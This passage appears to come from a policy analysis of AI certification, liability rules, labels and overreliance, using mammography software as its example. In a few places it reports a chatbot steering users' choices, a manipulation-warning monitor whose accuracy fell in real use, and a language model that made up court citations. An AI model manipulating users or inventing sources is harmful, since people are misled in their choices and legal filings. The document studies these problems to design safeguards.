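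Supervisors can limit risky investments directly and close a failing bank before its losses grow. The cross-country comparisons suggested that deposit insurance does less harm where supervisors have strong powers. But supervisors and politicians often put off closing a bank, partly because the loss of credit is unpopular with voters. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt suggest that an insurance law can reduce these delays by requiring supervisors to act promptly. If insurance covers every deposit, supervisors also have to find problems without any warning from worried depositors, and taxpayers pay more when supervisors find them late.

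### Liability protection that a company can lose

A similar design for AI would give certified companies partial protection from lawsuits and withdraw it from any company that hides a known fault. Suppose a company discovers a fault in its certified software that will cause $10 million of harm unless it spends $3 million to report and fix it in time. If the law removes 80% of the company's liability even if it hides the fault, keeping quiet costs it only $2 million, so it has a financial reason to do so.

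Now suppose the protection ends if the company knew about the fault and did not report it. If the injured people have an even chance of proving this, keeping quiet costs an average of (10 + 2)/2, or $6 million, so reporting is cheaper. Even a one-in-eight chance of proof would raise the cost of silence to $3 million. The example assumes that every injured person makes a claim, which is optimistic.

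The protection should also end if the company skips the monitoring its certifier requires, as it would under Ohio's bill. Otherwise a company could keep the protection by never looking for faults.

The legal protection a certificate gives also has to be limited enough that a hospital still saves money by running local checks. Limited protection may lead fewer companies to apply for a voluntary certificate, which is a loss if certification makes systems safer. But a certificate that attracts companies mainly by offering immunity will tend to attract those that expect to need that immunity.

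Insurers that price AI risks face the same problem as deposit insurers, which cover banks that can fail together. If 300 hospitals use the same software, one bad update can harm patients at all of them. A premium based on each hospital's own record would not reflect this shared risk. The insurer could charge more to cover a widely used system, or give a discount to hospitals that keep enough radiologists to work without it.

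### What a label should state

When people rely too much on an AI system because they are mistaken about how safe it is, they need information they can act on. A label for AI mammography software might read: "We tested version 4.2 as a second reader on 20,000 mammograms from four hospitals. It missed 12 of every 100 cancers. We have not tested it on women with breast implants." The figures are invented, but a hospital could use a label like this to decide how much checking to keep, including a full second reading for women with implants.

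The error rate has to apply to the task the buyer has in mind. Ibrahim and colleagues, in their paper on overreliance, ask what a score of 85% on MMLU, a common test of language models, would mean to an ordinary user. They suggest simple summaries of how well users can expect a system to perform.

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people about prototype AI labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels. The interviewees liked how simple the labels were, although some misunderstood parts of them. One said the big advantage was that "it helps me to land on a decision immediately". A quick decision is useful when someone is choosing between two models, but a label that makes the choice so quick may also discourage people from checking the chosen model's output.

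The 16 interviewees' trust depended most on the labelling body's credibility and the label's ease of use. The interviewees disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves. Eleven of them had built AI models, so the public might misunderstand more than they did. Fischer and colleagues recommend interactive labels that readers can adapt to their needs, to serve both experts and beginners.

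More detail doesn't always improve judgement. In the experiments with the fictional hiring system MyJob, a label that listed seven official requirements raised trust at least as much as a simple one. The list gave people more reasons to trust the system and none to doubt it. Similarly, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that showing clinicians the reasons for an AI's advice does not consistently stop them from accepting bad advice, and sometimes makes them trust it more.

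But in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong AI suggestions. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions the most, and partial ones reduced it less. Explanations probably helped here because anyone can add up the lengths of a route and see that the AI has made a mistake, whereas a coloured patch on a scan doesn't show whether the tissue under it is cancer.

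One way to choose what goes on a label is to ask whether each line could lead a reader to rely on the system less. A list of untested uses could have that effect, but a list of the procedures the company follows almost never would.

### Grades, expiry and withdrawal

Products with the same mark, such as the CE mark, can have undergone very different amounts of checking. Graded levels would show how much checking each product had. The table shows one possible scale.

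| Grade | What someone has checked | What the grade justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider checked its own documents | As much checking as for an uncertified system |
| 2 | An outside body examined the provider's procedures | A little more confidence that the provider will find and fix faults |
| 3 | An outside body tested the product on cases like the buyer's | Checking in proportion to the measured error rate |
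| 4 | The same, with continuous monitoring at the buyer's site | Less checking for as long as the results stay within set limits |

The records of medical device recalls give some reason to think that such grades would reflect real differences in safety. The main danger is that people would mistake the grade for a quality score. A mediocre system could reach grade 4 because an outside body had tested it thoroughly, while an excellent but untested one stayed at grade 1. Printing the error rate next to the grade would help. The label experiments compared a certificate with no certificate, or a simple label with a detailed one, so they cannot show whether people would rely less on a grade 2 system than on a grade 4 system.

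A certificate should also name the version that the certifier tested, and expire when the model changes. Retesting can be expensive. If each test took 3,000 random cases, enough to support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a company that updates its software every month would need 36,000 cases a year. It might hold back safety fixes to avoid retesting. A better rule would let companies release fixes immediately but mark the new version as untested in a public register. A hospital could bring back its second reader until the new test was complete.

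A safeguard's performance in real use can also differ from its test results when the model stays the same. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a program that warns people when a chatbot may be manipulating them. Its detector gave the intended answer in 92% of the cases the researchers used to choose it, but in only about 80% during the experiment. The researchers had picked the best of nine candidates, and the top score in such a comparison is usually a little inflated by luck. A certificate should therefore have an end date even if the company never updates the model, and renewal should be based on results from real use.

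Withdrawing a certificate is harder, because the certifier admits that it may have made a mistake and loses a paying customer. TRUSTe hardly ever withdrew one. Certifiers could promise in advance to suspend a certificate under set conditions, for example if monitored hospitals miss cancers at twice the certified rate. They would also have to tell everyone who bought the product about the suspension and the reason for it, since hardly anyone will check a certificate again after buying.

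If a sudden withdrawal of approval forced hundreds of hospitals to switch off their screening software on the same day, some women would wait longer for a diagnosis. The certifier could instead begin by withdrawing its approval for the software to work alone. Radiologists would again read every image but could still use the software's alerts. Vara's monitoring system can make a similar change at a single site.

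### Making checks cheaper

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that users defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check independently. It also describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice left them less accurate than they would have been with no advice. Ignoring the AI would lose much of this benefit, so the aim of a safeguard is to help users find the wrong answers quickly.

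A developer could publish its test results in a form that lets a hospital look up its own type of scanner in a few minutes. A certifier could lend hospitals a set of images with known answers to run through the software before they start using it. The certifier would have to keep the images secret and replace them regularly, or developers might train their systems on them. This costs money, but one certifier can spread the cost over every hospital. In the game-theory models, cheaper checks also gave developers more reason to keep their systems safe.

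Incident reports can help users decide which AI outputs to check. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and counted those that three language models all classified as involving overreliance. The number rose as people used AI more, while the share of all reports stayed steady. These counts cannot show how risky a system is, because nobody knows how many times people used it without trouble, and many failures never reach the database. The descriptions of incidents are more useful because they show users what kinds of errors to check for. For example, lawyers once filed a brief that cited six court cases a language model had made up, and anyone who has read about this knows to look up the citations first.

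A developer that reports its failures may look worse than one that hides them, so incident reporting works better alongside liability rules that punish concealment. Readers of incident reports also need to know how widely each system is used before they compare the counts.

Some designers try to ensure that users check an AI's work by adding a step where they must approve it. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built such steps into a system that helps researchers review scientific literature. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants (34.9%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without checking them further. These survey answers might not match what people would do with their own research, but they suggest that some users would approve the AI's work without checking it.

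### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A stronger method makes people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then change it, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

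When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. Across the three slower designs, that rate fell to 48%, and the share of right answers rose from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so these designs only partly undid the damage from bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the slower designs, and did not report a separate comparison between having people decide first and giving them the ordinary explanations.

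Across all the questions, people did about equally well with the slower designs (57% correct) and the ordinary ones (56%). If they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, and the published averages imply that correct answers fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right. The slower designs reduced excessive reliance but also some sensible reliance, so they are worthwhile only where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

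Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI presented a plan and a draft. Three of the five drafts contained planted errors. One group got a prompt to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second got a "what if" prompt about changing a step, a third got both, and a fourth got neither. People accepted faulty drafts less often with the assumptions prompt than with the "what if" prompt, but neither group differed significantly from the group with no prompt.

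Even that result is uncertain. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, accuracy was lowest with the assumptions prompt instead of highest. The adjusted analysis also reversed which tasks were hard, so swapped labels for right and wrong answers could explain the contradiction.

In *AI Watchdog*, 150 people made choices, such as which hotel to book, while a chatbot tried to steer them. Without protection, they followed the chatbot 71.7% of the time. A warning that appeared when the program detected manipulation lowered this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed the chatbot 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the other results. Writing the reply might have distracted people from the message they were supposed to examine. The paper also cites a 2026 study of decisions about mental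 health emergencies in which forcing people to think did not protect them from a biased AI.

Another drawback of such prompts is that participants disliked them, as Buçinca told *Communications of the ACM* for its article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. In the 2021 ratings, people found the slower designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5) but were only slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78, a gap that might be due to chance). A researcher quoted in the same article expects consumers to abandon systems that demand effort, but thinks doctors and judges may tolerate them. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to which prompt works, since Ghosh's participants found the "what if" prompt more helpful even though it was the less effective of the two.

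The prompts also seem to help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong in the meal experiment, people who enjoy demanding thought clearly improved, while the improvement among the rest was small and might have been due to chance. The prompts may therefore be least effective for careless users, who particularly need the help.

A hospital could hide the software's answer on a random tenth of images until the radiologist has decided. This would keep radiologists in practice and show how often they agree with the software when they haven't seen its answer. It would add little time, whereas making radiologists decide first on every image would lose much of the time the software saves.

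### Testing a label before launch

Designers can measure whether a label reduces checking by putting known errors into people's real work, showing the label to a random half of those people, and comparing how many errors each group catches. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly recommend controlled studies that plant errors and record how people check.

Planted errors can show how far people follow bad AI advice, as in a study described by Sánchez. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The study did not vary how the product was labeled,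 so it does not show whether a certificate makes people follow bad advice more.

For a label trial, the researchers could mix old mammograms with confirmed cancers into the radiologists' usual work and have the software mark some of them as normal. A separate team would hold the answers and remove the old images before any report reached a patient. Both groups would use the same software and read the same description of it, apart from the label. The radiologists would agree beforehand to a study with planted cases, without knowing which or how many.

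Suppose the software's improvement has cut its error rate by 20%, and radiologists without the label catch 80% of errors. As the break-even test showed, the improvement is used up if the label lowers their catch rate to 75%. The number of planted errors needed in each group to detect such a fall is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the label has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the results would vary by chance.

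If one case in 20 contains a planted error, each group must read 21,800 cases. With 20 errors per radiologist, that takes 55 radiologists per group. But the formula treats every error as an independent observation, while one radiologist's results are correlated because some radiologists are more careful than others. If that correlation is 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 107 radiologists per group. Each would read 400 cases, which takes a little over three hours at 30 seconds a case. Planting errors in a larger share of cases would shorten the trial, but it might also make the radiologists suspicious and hide the effect of the label.

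The table shows three possible results when the group without the label catches 80% of errors. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for 1,090 independent errors per group.

| Catch rate with the label | Change in percentage points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | −1 (−4.4 to +2.4) | Launch the label |
| 77% | −3 (−6.4 to +0.4) | Extend the trial |
| 70% | −10 (−13.6 to −6.4) | Delay publicity and change the label |

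The second result is the easiest to misuse. The fall in checking is not statistically significant, so a company could truthfully announce that the trial found no significant effect. But the data would still be consistent with a fall of more than five points, enough to cancel the improvement. The company should launch only when the whole range of effects consistent with the data is above the break-even limit.

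The limit is stricter if the label also increases use, which this trial does not measure. With 10% more use, radiologists would have to catch at least 77.3% of errors to keep total harm from rising. The researchers should also record how long radiologists take and how often they reject correct results. A label that lowers the share of errors caught by two percentage points might still be worth having if it prevents many needless recalls.

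A delay should apply only to the publicity. Patients should get the improved software straight away, while the researchers try other versions of the label, such as one that gives the share of cancers the software misses. The researchers should also repeat the measurement after some months, because experience with the software may weaken the label's effect. A certifier that uses one label for many products could spread the cost of the trial over all of them.

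### Is it paternalistic to delay good news?

Someone could object that the improvement is real and people have a right to know about it. Hiding it from them because they might relax too much treats adults as unable to handle the truth. And if a radiologist knowingly checks less so that they can see more patients, that may be a good use of the improvement.

The last point is a reason for the trial to measure time and benefits as well as errors. The rest of the objection is weaker when the people who check less carefully are not the ones who get hurt. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, but delaying a badge for hospital software mainly protects patients, who have no say in how carefully the radiologist checks. The objection is much stronger for a chatbot that people use to look into their own rashes. In that case, the developer should publish the improvement along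 with the remaining error rate and let people decide.

The certifier can also delay publicity without secrecy, by holding back the badge and the advertising while it publishes the full test results in a public register from the first day and answers anyone who asks. A badge reduces those results to a single impression. If a trial has shown that this impression makes people miss more errors than the improvement prevents, changing the badge is closer to correcting a misleading advertisement than to censorship.

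Delaying the publication of a certificate still harms some people, such as patients whose hospital would have adopted good software if it had seen the certificate. The delay should therefore have a fixed limit, perhaps six months, and the company's competitors should have no part in the decision to delay. Nobody should delay news of a fault on these grounds.

The same concern applies to the alternatives. In *AI Watchdog*, the warning changed people's choices, but they did not report being more aware of manipulation. The paper describes such a monitor as a second layer of persuasion and calls for independent audits of it. A label that gives a hospital the error rate at least lets the hospital disagree with the figure and make its own decision.
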